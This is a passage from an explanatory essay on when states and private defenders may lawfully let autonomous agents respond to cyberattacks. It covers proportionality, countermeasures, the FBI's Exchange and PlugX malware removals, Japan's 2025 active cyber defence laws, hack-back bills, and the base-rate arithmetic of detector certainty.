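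A response in self-defence can be proportionate without matching the attack. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, imagines a state that damages the machinery of a defence plant by hacking its control system. The victim could respond by attacking the control systems of several defence plants or by temporarily cutting off power to the attacker's armed forces. Destroying the attacker's whole power grid would be disproportionate because it goes far beyond both the original damage and what is needed to prevent further attacks.

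Experts differ on how this test treats bystanders. Schmitt's definition covers only the force required to end the attack, and the US Standing Rules of Engagement use similar wording. O'Meara also asks whether the whole defensive operation does excessive harm to civilians or other states. O'Meara's test therefore includes harm to the pharmacy's customers, while Schmitt's leaves their protection to other rules, some of which apply only in war.

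The main example is the law on the conduct of hostilities, which applies to each attack during an armed conflict, in addition to the limits on self-defence. Attackers may aim only at military targets, and the civilian harm they expect must not be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Suppose an enemy's army were using the rented server. Disabling it for an hour might gain very little if the army had ten others ready, and the loss of the pharmacy's site could then be excessive even if the overall campaign was restrained. An agent could count the enemy's servers, but it would need to know the commander's plans to judge the military advantage of disabling one for an hour.

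### Countermeasures

Most intrusions fall far short of an armed attack, and Stroppa found that no state had publicly classed any cyber operation as an armed attack. For lesser breaches, a state may be able to take a *countermeasure*, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make the responsible state stop its breach or repair the harm. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, stresses that countermeasures may not be used to punish. The "heavy costs" that Don Bacon wanted to impose would qualify only if they were meant to make the responsible state comply with its obligations.

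The conditions come mainly from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The first is that a state must already have breached international law, and this alone rules out many responses. Dias discusses the 2022 ransomware attacks on Costa Rica, when criminals based in Russia disrupted public services and doctors could not open patients' records. If a state was behind the attacks, Costa Rica could have taken countermeasures against it, such as by trying to disable the servers used to launch the ransomware. If the criminals acted alone, Costa Rica would have needed to show that some state had breached a duty of its own, for example by failing to take steps to stop them.

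A countermeasure excuses a state only from duties it owes to the state responsible for the attack. Suppose one country's intelligence service attacks the hospital through a rented server in a second country, which knows nothing about it. Disabling that server could breach the second country's sovereignty, and the first country's guilt would not excuse the breach. The injured state could instead act against the first country, for instance by withholding a payment it owes that country, because a countermeasure need not target the machines used in the attack or even involve computers. An agent that picks its target on technical grounds, by striking back at the nearest address, may therefore act against the wrong country.

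A countermeasure must also be *commensurate* with the injury suffered, taking into account how serious the breach was and which rights were at stake. It should be suited to making the other state comply, but it should also bear some relation to the original injury, so a very harsh measure can fail this requirement even if nothing milder would have worked.

Two older disputes show how judges apply proportionality. In the Air Service case of 1978, France had refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller plane in London on its route to Paris, and the United States threatened to stop all Air France flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The tribunal found this not clearly disproportionate, and remarked that such judgements can "at best be accomplished by approximation". The ICJ was stricter in 1997, in a case about a joint dam project that Hungary had abandoned. Czechoslovakia had responded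 by diverting the Danube, which the court found disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. Margulies concludes from these cases that a state should not damage an interest much more important than the one it lost. By that standard, shutting down a foreign hospital over the theft of an appointment list would be disproportionate, even if the shutdown were brief.

Countermeasures should be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. Margulies considers denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic until it stops working. These usually meet the standard because the network recovers when the flood ends. But they have no built-in time limit, and even a short attack can have permanent consequences, such as when an investor misses the chance to sell a falling share. The pharmacy's site might return after an hour, but a customer could already have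 missed a dose. An agent that pauses a server for a fixed period is therefore much easier to defend than one that wipes its disk, though the harm may still outlast the pause.

Before taking countermeasures, the injured state should call on the responsible state to stop, give notice of the countermeasures and offer to negotiate. An agent that strikes back within a second would leave no time for these steps. The Articles allow "urgent countermeasures" without notice, and several governments interpret the duty to notify loosely. Schmitt writes that France, the Netherlands and the United States reject the duty where a warning would make the countermeasure less likely to work. The UK also denies that it must always give notice, arguing that a warning could reveal sensitive capabilities.

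Stroppa reads the exception more narrowly, arguing that urgency can excuse a state from announcing its countermeasure but not from first demanding that the breach stop. An agent could send that demand automatically, but a demand that arrives a second before the response gives the other state no real chance to comply. Dias thinks the existing rules can accommodate fast and covert responses. The British view, if right, would remove one obstacle, but an autonomous agent would still have to identify the responsible state and set a proportionate response.

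### The plea of necessity and retorsion

A separate justification, the *plea of necessity*, lets a state break an obligation when this is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. It is different from the necessity requirement, which is to use the mildest measure that works. The state does not have to know who caused the peril or show that anybody broke the law. The state may infringe the rights of an innocent country, as long as it does not seriously impair that country's essential interests.

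The plea of necessity suits the case of the rented server better than a countermeasure does. A threat to patients' lives could endanger public health, which the Tallinn experts list among the interests that may be essential, and losing one pharmacy's website would probably not seriously harm the host country. But the response must be the only way to protect the patients. If isolating the records server would also protect them, the plea fails, even if that is less convenient for the hospital. The plea is also unavailable to a state that contributed to the situation, which might exclude a government that had left a known flaw unrepaired for a year.

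Schmitt warns that an agent would need very careful programming to recognise an essential interest and a grave peril. The French government holds that invoking the plea of necessity is a political decision that officials must make case by case. A government could still decide in advance that its hospitals' records are an essential interest, but whether a particular intrusion puts them in grave peril and leaves no other way to protect them depends on the circumstances at the time.

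*Retorsion* is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as expelling diplomats or ending voluntary aid. In cyberspace, a state might block another country's traffic at its own border, slow an attack, or watch the intruder through a decoy. Stroppa considers retorsion the only kind of response that states can cautiously leave to agents, because the law does not require proportionality or attribution for it. This permission is useful to a hospital but incomplete because, like PPD-20, it does little to protect the hospital's patients.

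Stroppa also suggests that an agent could gain access to the adversary's network without using it, and leave the next step to officials. Haataja notes, however, that the French and Iranian positions suggest that any unauthorised entry into their systems violates sovereignty, and an act that breaches international law cannot be retorsion. To comply with every government's reading of the law, an agent would have to stay out of systems in other countries.

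### Can an agent meet these conditions?

Stroppa concludes that agents are currently unfit to exercise self-defence, take countermeasures or invoke the plea of necessity. They can help trace an operation to a machine, for instance through its internet address or serial number. Legal attribution requires more, because it may depend on who gave the hackers their orders, and the evidence may come from a human informant. Stroppa also argues that agents cannot tell when to stop, and that they cannot calibrate a response because someone has to weigh the seriousness of an injury as well as its size.

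Language models now routinely weigh written reports, technical logs and political context together, so Stroppa's claim that qualitative assessments "cannot be encoded into a computer program" is outdated. The objection about stopping a countermeasure was never very strong, because a timer can end one. Problems of evidence and authority remain. The hospital's agent doesn't have the intelligence service's files, and a model that reads everything available can still be confidently wrong about which government is responsible. Even if a machine's answer is accurate, a government may also want to decide for itself whether to accuse another state.

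Schmitt is more permissive, finding nothing in the law of countermeasures that excludes autonomous tools as such. A state could in principle launch an automatic hack-back (a counter-intrusion into the attacker's systems), but it would need a relatively high degree of certainty about which state was responsible.

Haataja argues that an automatic hack-back is harder to keep lawful than a planned offensive operation. States can usually foresee the effects of a planned operation, so they can design the agent to keep it lawful. In a hack-back, the agent has to make complex legal and factual assessments about an attack that somebody else designed. If it makes them badly, it may cause unintended harm and escalate the conflict.

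### Margulies's bargain

Margulies is less worried than Stroppa about letting agents respond, provided that states prepare properly. He argues that very strict rules reward whoever attacks first, because a victim that fears overshooting will respond too weakly. He would therefore give victim states a "margin of appreciation", or some latitude, when they judge how strong a proportionate response may be. In return, they would have to take four kinds of *feasible precautions*, which are steps that are practicable given their resources and the tactical situation:

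- **Reconnaissance.** The state maps an adversary's networks before any attack. Margulies would make espionage compulsory where it is feasible, including planting malware that watches the adversary and can respond later.
- **Coordination.** Several different methods check each other's conclusions. Margulies points to the Boeing 737 Max, where software relied on a single faulty sensor and two planes crashed.
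- **Repair.** The state helps to fix collateral harm, for example by sending a software patch to a third country, through a neutral organisation if necessary.
- **Review.** Independent experts examine what the agent did and why, and designers then correct it.

He concedes that the law does not yet impose these precautions as a general duty outside the conduct of hostilities. He claims only that, under existing law, a state that has taken them has better evidence that it acted with care.

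The case for latitude relies heavily on the word "approximation" in the Air Service award. Margulies reads it as permission to exceed the original injury somewhat, since nobody would object to a response that fell short of it. But the tribunal may only have meant that nobody can precisely compare a refused change of aircraft with a ban on flights. Even if Margulies is right, the award offers little support for latitude towards an innocent third country, because the dispute involved only two states, one of which had allegedly broken their agreement. Margulies would still let the margin cover some harm to neutral states too.

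Each precaution also has a practical weakness. Reconnaissance works best against a known adversary with stable networks. A criminal may have rented the server that morning, and last month's map wouldn't show that a pharmacy now shares it. A state that finds malware planted in advance may see it as a breach of sovereignty and as preparation for an attack. Coordination helps only if the methods fail in different ways. Three models that rely on the same forged evidence will all identify the wrong country. Repair cannot restore a missed dose of medicine, and Margulies admits that it is the least practicable of the four precautions, though he suggests that the other three might be enough to earn the latitude. Review happens after the first victim has been harmed, so it can only help protect others from the agent's mistakes.

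Whether preparation can replace judgement during an attack depends on which facts might change. A government can test beforehand how far its own tool spreads, whether its effects wear off, and which attacks its firewalls can stop. Margulies therefore argues for reversing the usual order in self-defence during an all-out attack on a power grid, so that the victim may rely on earlier tests of its milder defences instead of pausing to assess them. This is reasonable when a pause would leave the state unable to respond. He does not extend the argument to slower threats. If officials find malicious emails addressed to staff at a power plant, they have time to warn the staff and search the network, so immediate force would be unlawful.

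The argument works less well for countermeasures, because they are limited by the injury suffered, which nobody can measure before it happens. A rule written in advance could forbid the agent to disable a machine for longer than the attack disabled the hospital's own. This would control duration, but it would not account for who else depends on that machine or how serious the original breach was. The International Law Commission expected states to decide on urgent countermeasures case by case. An instant response at full strength would also go against O'Meara's advice that states limit their first response until they understand the full threat, because they might otherwise do more than the attack turns out to justify.

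A government can take precautions that limit what its agent may do, such as approving only tools that it has tested and whose effects it can reverse. But these precautions are a poor substitute for finding out who attacked and who else the response would harm.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

An agent's autonomy does not relieve the state that uses it of legal responsibility. Schmitt treats the agent as a tool because people program it and decide to deploy it. If a military unit launches an agent, the operation is attributable to the unit's state, even if nobody could have predicted the result.

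Whether an unforeseen result breaks the law depends on the rule. Schmitt and Haataja agree that a state can violate sovereignty without meaning to. Haataja says the same of the ban on force, so a programming error could put a state in breach if the effects are serious enough. The rule against intervention is different because a state breaches it only if it intends to coerce. If an agent accidentally took down a server that a foreign government needs to run an election, that would not be unlawful intervention, but it could still breach sovereignty by interfering with a task that belongs to the government.

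A state might reply that it made an honest and reasonable mistake. The answer again varies:

- In the conduct of hostilities, such a mistake about the facts can excuse the state.
- In self-defence, the Tallinn experts would excuse a reasonable mistake about the need for force, but an ICJ judgment of 2003 seems to point the other way.
- For countermeasures, the International Law Commission says that a state acts at its own risk, and most of the Tallinn experts agree. A minority would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake here too.

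A mistake about the law does not excuse a state. This includes a mistake about where the threshold for an armed attack lies, even though governments have never agreed on that threshold.

Schmitt would generally hold the state responsible even for a reasonable mistake, except where the rule it broke requires intent. If such a mistake were an excuse, the innocent country would bear the loss, because a state owes reparations only for a wrongful act. He adds that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more sense it makes for that state to bear the risk. Holding states responsible gives governments a reason to limit their agents before anything goes wrong. However, a state with a well-tested agent may owe reparations for an accident that no amount of care would have prevented.

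Strict responsibility of this kind also limits what Margulies's precautions can achieve. Suppose the agent checks every available record, finds no sign of the pharmacy, and permanently destroys the server. The government can prove that it took care, but the host country's complaint still stands, because a breach of sovereignty does not depend on carelessness. Proof of care would help more in an argument about whether the response was proportionate. But O'Meara thinks the law of self-defence prohibits a tool outright if nobody can estimate the harm it may do to civilians, as with malware that spreads uncontrollably.

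If a privately owned hospital acts on its own initiative, its government would not usually be held responsible for the damage as if it had ordered the operation, though it may be responsible for knowingly letting its territory be used to harm other states. The hospital cannot justify the operation as a countermeasure, because only states may take countermeasures. If it disables the rented server, the pharmacy and the hosting company would have to seek a remedy mainly under domestic law.

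## When may a defender act on machines it does not own?

Under domestic law, the answer depends first on who owns the machine and whether the owner has agreed. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer or damage its data without authorisation, and some victims can also sue. Britain and Japan have similar laws. None has a general exception for victims who hack their attackers, though the US act exempts authorised law enforcement and intelligence work. A private hospital that disabled the rented server would risk prosecution both at home and in the country where the server is located.

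### From decoys to disabling a machine

The table lists six kinds of active defence, from least to most intrusive. The last column gives US law in outline.

| Measure | How it works | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | A fake server or file attracts an intruder and wastes their time | Anyone, on their own network |
| Tracking beacon | A stolen file contacts its owner when somebody opens it | Unclear for private defenders, since the beacon may run code on another person's machine |
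| Redirecting malicious traffic | Infected machines that call the attacker reach the defender's server instead | Anyone who lawfully controls the address they call |
| Taking over a control server | The defender gains the machine from which the attacker sends commands | The hosting company, or police with legal authority |
| Deleting malware from victims' machines | The defender removes the hostile program remotely | The owner, anyone with the owner's consent, or police with a warrant |
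| Disabling an attacker's machine | The machine stops working for everyone who uses it | Its owner, or police, armed forces and intelligence agencies under their own powers |

A beacon, a file that reports back when opened, can be more or less intrusive. Suppose the hospital plants a fake patient file that loads a picture from the hospital's server when opened. The thief's own software requests the picture and reveals its IP address in doing so. The hospital would come close to hacking if the file instead contained a program that searched the thief's computer.

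Redirecting traffic can also give a defender more power than it wants. In September 2023 the French security firm Sekoia acquired the one IP address that a strain of the spying program PlugX contacted for commands. According to Botconf's *Unplugging PlugX*, hundreds of thousands of IP addresses contacted Sekoia's server within weeks, and whoever controlled that server could send the infected computers any command. Sekoia had not broken into any computers, but a command to delete the malware would have changed machines belonging to other people. Security Affairs reports that Sekoia let national authorities decide whether to delete it because of the legal risk. Sekoia offered each country data on the infections in its territory, a process it called "sovereign disinfection".

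The hospital could more simply ask the hosting company to suspend the attacker's account. The company is allowed to act on its own server and can leave the pharmacy's site running. It may take days to reply, but an agent could send the request immediately while cutting the session.

### The Exchange web shells

In early 2021, hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state exploited previously unknown flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. They planted *web shells*, scripts that let them control a server remotely. Microsoft announced the flaws on 2 March, and many owners cleaned their servers, but hundreds of web shells remained at the end of the month. The FBI sought a warrant from a federal magistrate judge in Texas, and on 13 April the government announced that the FBI had removed one group's remaining web shells from "hundreds" of computers in the United States. The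 exact number is blacked out in the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021).

The FBI had the passwords to the web shells. Agents copied each web shell as evidence, then sent a command through it that told the server to delete only that file. The warrant, which ran for 14 days, barred them from copying anything else or altering how the server worked. Beforehand, the FBI had briefed an outside expert and tested the command on its own server, where it removed the web shell without affecting other files or services.

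The operation was very narrow. The Justice Department said the FBI had not patched the flaws or looked for other malware, so hackers who had used a web shell to install a second way in could still get back. Owners learned of the operation only afterwards, when the FBI emailed them or asked their internet providers to notify them.

Just Security's *Hack-to-Patch by Law Enforcement Is a Dangerous Practice* objects to the FBI entering companies' servers without warning, because a company's security tools and staff would see the FBI as another intruder and might begin an expensive emergency response. The article gives even more weight to the risk of collateral harm, and doubts that an in-house test and a briefing can rule out such harm on hundreds of business servers, especially if later operations are more ambitious.

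The FBI answered that most of the remaining owners would not find the web shells or could not remove them, and that a warning might reach the hackers, who could then change the web shells. In a later clean-up of more than 200,000 devices, hackers did try to stop the FBI, but failed, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China*. But Just Security points out that the FBI argued against telling the public, not against quietly telling each owner. A message naming the exact file might have worked where a month of general warnings had failed.

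An older case suggests that notifying owners can clear most infections. In 2011 the FBI gave internet providers the addresses of machines infected with malware called Coreflood, and the providers warned their customers. *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* (Edgar, 2024) reports that infections in the United States fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000. That is a good reason for a defender to notify owners first when there is time, and to delete only the malware that remains.

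### PlugX

By 2024, French police had access to the server at the address Sekoia had taken over, and the FBI worked with them to clean computers in the United States. When an infected machine contacted the server, the server requested the machine's internet address and, if it was American, sent a self-delete command that the hackers had built into PlugX. The command stopped the program and removed its files, its folder and the settings that restarted it.

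The FBI tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions or transmit the owner's content, which the warrants did not allow agents to collect. According to the Justice Department, the operation ran under nine successive warrants from August 2024 to January 2025 and removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. Because the FBI often knew only a victim's IP address, it notified owners afterwards through their internet providers and published a notice.

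At least 45,000 U.S. IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*. The FBI cleaned about a tenth as many machines, but one machine can have many addresses over time, so the difference is not a count of the machines it missed. Still, a clean-up of this kind is never complete. PlugX spreads on USB sticks, and the command that the affidavit describes removes files only from the computer, so an infected stick could reinfect it.

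The affidavit also states that the command would affect only machines in the United States, although a footnote says that an IP address shows location only "within limits". A laptop in Toronto that connects through an American company's network might appear to be in the United States. Deleting spyware from it would do its owner little harm, but the FBI would have acted on a machine in Canada under a warrant for machines in the United States.

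Edgar's main criticism applies to both operations. A judge who issues a search warrant asks whether there is probable cause to believe that the target holds evidence or tools of a crime. The judge does not have to ask whether the operation will work or what could go wrong, and hears only from the government. The warrant limits what agents may touch, but it does not impose a proportionality test. Bloomberg Law's *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice* makes the related point that in the Exchange operation, the FBI used a rule for search warrants mainly to remove code.

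Edgar thinks the operations were valuable and apparently harmless, but wants Congress to give them a proper legal basis. The law would cover only innocent owners' hijacked devices, and only where voluntary methods had failed. An operation could not interfere with a device's legitimate functions or copy other data. Judges could seek independent technical advice, and the government would have to audit the results and report its mistakes. Most of these conditions would also suit an agent. The audit would fill a gap, because the public evidence that nothing broke comes mainly from the agencies that ran the operations.

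### Japan's active cyber defence law

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed two laws that together let the police and the Self-Defense Forces enter and neutralise a computer involved in an attack, even if it is abroad. Officers might log in through a known weakness, then stop or delete the attacking program or change the settings to lock the attacker out. They can also order the machine's administrator to act.

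Only officers designated by the head of the National Police Agency may use the police power. Before acting, they must see an attack or suspicious traffic and have an urgent need to prevent serious harm to life, health or property. They may then take the measures normally considered necessary to prevent that harm. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to join the police in responding to a highly organised attack from abroad on important computers, if the response requires the military's special skills or information. Separate provisions let the Self-Defense Forces protect their own computers and those of US forces in Japan.

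For a server abroad, the procedure has several stages. It appears in the National Security Council's *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), the government's operating guidelines, and in the National Cybersecurity Office's *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), an official guide to the laws:

1. The National Security Council, which the prime minister chairs, deliberates on a policy for responding to the attack campaign.
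2. The National Cybersecurity Office divides the work between the police and the Self-Defense Forces.
3. The police or the forces consult the foreign minister, who checks that international law allows the operation.
4. An independent commission approves the operation.
5. Officers carry it out under the command of the head of the police agency or the defence minister, and follow the legal procedure for notifying the machine's administrator.
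6. Ministers report back to the council.

The commission has a chair and four members, whom the prime minister appoints with the consent of both houses of parliament. If there is no time to get its approval, officers may act first but must promptly notify the commission, which can then issue recommendations. Even in an emergency, they must consult the foreign minister before acting abroad, so they cannot respond there within seconds. Under the guidelines, ministries coordinate in advance once a policy exists for a campaign, which is meant to save time.

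The government expects to rely on the plea of necessity if an operation would otherwise breach another country's sovereignty. Under that plea, officials would not need to know who controls the attacking server, but they would have a weak case for entering it if the victim could safely isolate its own server.

According to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), the commission began work on 1 April 2026 and the neutralisation powers took effect on 1 October, but the government's new powers to collect communications data do not start until November 2027. Until then, officers can disable attacking machines but lack one of the main tools the law provides for finding them. This data collection is also the most disputed part of the programme, because the constitution protects the secrecy of communications, as Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations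 in Oct* (2026) noted.

In October, hackers broke into trading servers at the internet company GMO, demanded money and threatened more than 70 brokers. Stan's *GMO asks Japan for active cyber defence after hack* (2026) reports that the company refused to pay and asked the Japanese government to strike back. But Jxck's *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか* (2026), a Japanese programmer's guide to the system, explains that the law gives companies no way to request an operation and that the government does not announce the ones it carries out. The public will get some figures later, because the commission has to tell parliament the number of approvals and emergency notices.

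Political pressure is growing nonetheless. Japan's government said in late October that it wanted to disable the computers behind the cyberattacks, according to *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an* (Ziegler, 2026). In November it announced an emergency security package after breaches at dozens of companies and agencies, and it was considering whether to monitor domestic communications too, according to *Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms* (Nippon.com, 2026).

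### Should victims be allowed to hack back?

GMO wanted the state to act on its behalf. Supporters of private hack-back would instead let the victim, or a security firm it hires, act directly.

The best-known US attempt to let defenders act on machines they do not own is the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act. Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced it in 2017, and Graves reintroduced it with Josh Gottheimer in 2019. Congress passed neither version. The bill would have protected victims from prosecution for using beacons. It would also have given them a defence to criminal charges if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt a continuing attack on their own network, or monitor the attacker's behaviour. They would have had to notify the FBI and wait for it to acknowledge the notice, but they would not have needed its permission. People they harmed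 could still have sued them.

The defence did not cover a victim who deliberately destroyed other people's data, recklessly caused injury or financial loss, or endangered public safety. It also excluded intrusive access to an intermediary's computer, meaning one that the attacker uses but does not own or mainly control. The hospital's rented server belongs to a hosting company and also serves a pharmacy, so it would probably count as an intermediary. Since attackers usually route their traffic through other people's machines, the bill would often have failed to help the victims it was written for. The bill also could not have protected anyone from prosecution in another country.

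Supporters first argue that such action could deter attackers, who can try repeatedly at little risk but might be more careful if victims could expose them or disrupt their tools. The think tank Third Way estimated in 2018 that fewer than 1% of malicious cyber incidents in the United States led to any enforcement action against the attackers. Even the FBI's successful clean-ups were slow. It acted on the Exchange web shells about six weeks after Microsoft's announcement, and it got its first PlugX warrant eleven months after Sekoia took over the address.

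Opponents reply that hack-back would deter few attackers, because the damage would fall mostly on the owners of hijacked or shared machines. A victim may also pick the wrong target altogether, and an attacker could cause this mistake by routing an attack through a rival's network.

The bill's sponsors anticipated this objection. Their text called for action only by qualified defenders with high confidence in who had attacked them. Reconnaissance might raise that confidence before a defender disrupted anything. The weakness is that the victim would judge its own qualifications and evidence. The bill offered FBI review of planned measures but did not require it.

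Some companies able to hack back have opposed a legal right to do so. In 2018, Georgia's legislature passed a computer crime bill with an exemption for "active defense". The governor vetoed it after Google and Microsoft urged him to, partly because companies might use the exemption against competitors. Microsoft had seen such a measure go wrong in 2014, when it obtained a court order to take over internet domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose services criminals were abusing. No-IP said that millions of its customers' legitimate addresses stopped working. Supporters of hacking back can fairly answer that courts and governments make mistakes too, but No-IP knew who had caused the problem and could dispute the order, while the victim of a secret hack-back might never learn what had happened.

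The other main objection is that private action could start or worsen a conflict between states. A company that strikes a foreign intelligence service cannot control how that government reacts, and the retaliation may hit somebody else. The notice to the FBI was meant to reduce this danger by giving officials a chance to object, for example if the target was part of an investigation, but it would have worked only if they read it in time.

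Some newer proposals give the government more control. Representative David Schweikert's Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, introduced in August 2025, would let the president license private parties to act against foreign cybercriminals, much as governments once licensed private ships to seize enemy vessels. Licence holders would have to post a bond, which would give them a financial reason to follow the licence's terms. In its March 2026 national cyber strategy, the White House promised incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, but a strategy cannot change criminal law.

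Licences would address the objection that private hackers act without authority, but the United States would probably be responsible under international law for its licence holders' mistakes abroad. Sekoia's approach to the PlugX malware seems a better model. Sekoia, a private firm, took over the address that the malware contacted and identified a way to delete the malware, and public authorities decided whether to use that method on people's computers. The process was slow, but governments can speed it up with faster courts and standing procedures, without letting each victim choose its own targets.

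### What has anyone proposed to give an autonomous agent?

Agents can already run decoys and block traffic on their owners' networks without raising most of these problems. The PlugX clean-up automated action on other people's machines. Sekoia built a portal where participating countries could select networks to clean. If an infected machine's address matched their criteria, the server sent it a small deletion program and logged the action. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that the campaign sent 59,475 deletion programs to 5,539 addresses.

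This is a very strict form of pre-authorisation. People had chosen the malware, the action and the territory, and the software only checked whether each machine met those criteria. It could not switch to a stronger method on its own if the deletion failed. Japan's system leaves even less to software. The official guide mentions automatic processing for sorting communications data, so that no person sees irrelevant messages, but says that designated officers acting under command carry out neutralisation.

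DARPA, the US military's research agency, went much further with Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems, a research programme it launched in 2017. The programme set out to develop agents that would exploit known flaws to enter networks containing hijacked machines, move through those networks, find the malware and neutralise it with as few side effects as possible. The agents would choose their own route and response. Developing a working agent would not, however, have given anyone the legal authority to release it on other people's networks.

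Schmitt and Margulies both leave some room for autonomous responses, but they are writing about states. The hack-back bills were written for human victims and do not address whether software could make the required judgements for them.

The most famous example is MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that may never have been finished. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked thousands of its documents, described it to the journalist James Bamford for an August 2014 profile in Wired. Snowden said the software would watch internet traffic for patterns that marked the start of a foreign attack, block the attack automatically, and be able to counterattack with no person involved.

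Almost everything the public knows about the programme comes from that account. Snowden did not say what "firing back" would involve, and it could mean anything from flooding a server with traffic to wiping its disk. There is no public record of whether the NSA completed the system, used it, or limited its targets or force. The account is therefore evidence that somebody in government may have considered automatic retaliation, but it does not show that an agency has practised it.

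Snowden objected that, to spot attacks, the system would have to examine practically all traffic entering the country, including private messages. He also objected that attackers can disguise their origin. A person in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the software might then strike a Russian hospital.

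## How sure must an agent be before it acts?

Snowden feared that software would retaliate against the wrong country. The hospital's agent could make a more basic mistake by treating a contractor's backup as an attack. Soldiers can also misidentify a target, so armed forces require *positive identification* before they open fire.

### "Reasonable certainty"

In 2003, US ground troops in Iraq carried a card summarising their rules of engagement. It defined positive identification as a reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. Soldiers who were less certain had to refer the decision to the next higher commander.

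The card gave no percentage, and more formal texts don't either. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) defines positive identification by the methods that produce it, such as visual recognition and electronic friend-or-foe systems, and leaves major commands to set their own requirements. According to *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, the law of war requires "a reasonable level of certainty" that a target is a valid military objective, but sources explain that level differently. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) questions the tendency to treat it as one particular threshold.

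A vague standard can work for soldiers, because a commander or a court can ask afterwards what a reasonable person would have done with the same information. A software agent needs a condition it can test before it acts. It also can't use most of the listed methods, because they observe physical objects. It has only records, which an intruder may have altered.

Two military practices transfer better to cyber agents. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intel Targeting Guide* advises analysts to combine several sources to reach a decision "with reasonable certainty". Soldiers also use mild measures to help them judge whether something is a threat. At a checkpoint, they slow an approaching car with signs, barriers and lasers, and watch how the driver reacts. The chapter *Rules of Engagement* (2020) in the *Operational Law Handbook* describes this as a "threat assessment process". The hospital's agent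 could similarly ask the contractor to confirm the login by phone. Cutting the session would be a poorer test, because a backup program and an attacker would both reconnect.

### Malice, involvement and responsibility

An agent may need to answer up to three questions, depending on what it wants to do.

| Question | Useful evidence | Response that depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this activity malicious? | Login records, files opened, the account's habits, the maintenance schedule | Blocking on the defender's own network |
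| Is this machine part of it? | Traffic records, the hosting company's records, the attacker's program on the machine | Acting on an outside machine |
| Who is responsible? | Code shared with earlier attacks, payments for servers, intercepted messages, informants | A countermeasure against a state |

US targeting doctrine divides a target in much the same way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* quotes a military manual's example of a front company (an entity) that ships lethal aid (a function) for a terrorist network (the adversary). In the hospital's case, the entity is the rented server, the function is relaying the attack, and the adversary is whoever gives the orders.

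The agent only has to judge whether the activity is malicious before it cuts the session. Cutting it works equally well against a criminal or a spy, whether they rented the foreign server or hijacked it.

Disabling that server requires evidence about the server itself. A two-way session shows that traffic passes through its address, but several customers may share the address, and the attacker's program may be running on another machine that uses this one as a relay. The attacker may also have already left. The hosting company could settle much of this by checking its records, which the hospital can't see.

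A countermeasure also requires attribution to a state, and even perfect attribution would not show that this particular server took part. A government that wanted to disable the server as a countermeasure must therefore establish that the activity is malicious, that the server is involved, and which state is responsible. If it is 90% sure of each, assuming the earlier ones are true, it is only about 73% sure of all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

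### Why a good detector is usually wrong

Even telling whether an event is malicious is hard, because attacks are rare. Suppose the hospital's systems record 1,000,000 events, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. It flags about 10 malicious events and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

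Further checks help a lot if their errors are independent. In the table, the second check catches 95% of the malicious events that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The third catches 90% and also wrongly flags 1%.

| Stage | Malicious events left | Harmless events left | Chance that an event is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 9.9 | 1,000 | About 1% |
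| After the second check | 9.4 | 10 | About 48% |
| After the third check | 8.5 | 0.1 | About 99% |

The general rule uses odds, meaning the number of malicious events divided by the number of harmless ones:

*odds after a check = odds before it × (share of malicious events caught ÷ share of harmless events flagged)*

The detector multiplies the odds by 990 (99% ÷ 0.1%), raising them from about 1 to 100,000 to only about 1 to 100. People who assume that an alarm from a "99% accurate" detector is 99% likely to be real are ignoring the starting odds, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*.

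The result also depends on how common malicious events are, which the hospital can only guess because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed. If one event per million were malicious instead of ten, the same three checks would give about 89% certainty, not 99%.

Requiring more certainty also means missing more attacks. An agent that acts only when all three checks agree will ignore about 1.5 of the 10 malicious events. Adding human review has the same effect. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates that having analysts review every alert, instead of about an eighth of them, cuts the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7% but lowers detection from 97.1% to 88.5%. This assumes that analysts recognise 90% of real attacks.

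### Checks that make the same mistake

Real checks are seldom independent. The thousand harmless events that trigger the detector are the ones that look most like attacks, so they are likely to trigger other checks too. The contractor's backup runs at an odd hour, connects from abroad and copies thousands of files, so separate checks on time, location and data volume would all flag it.

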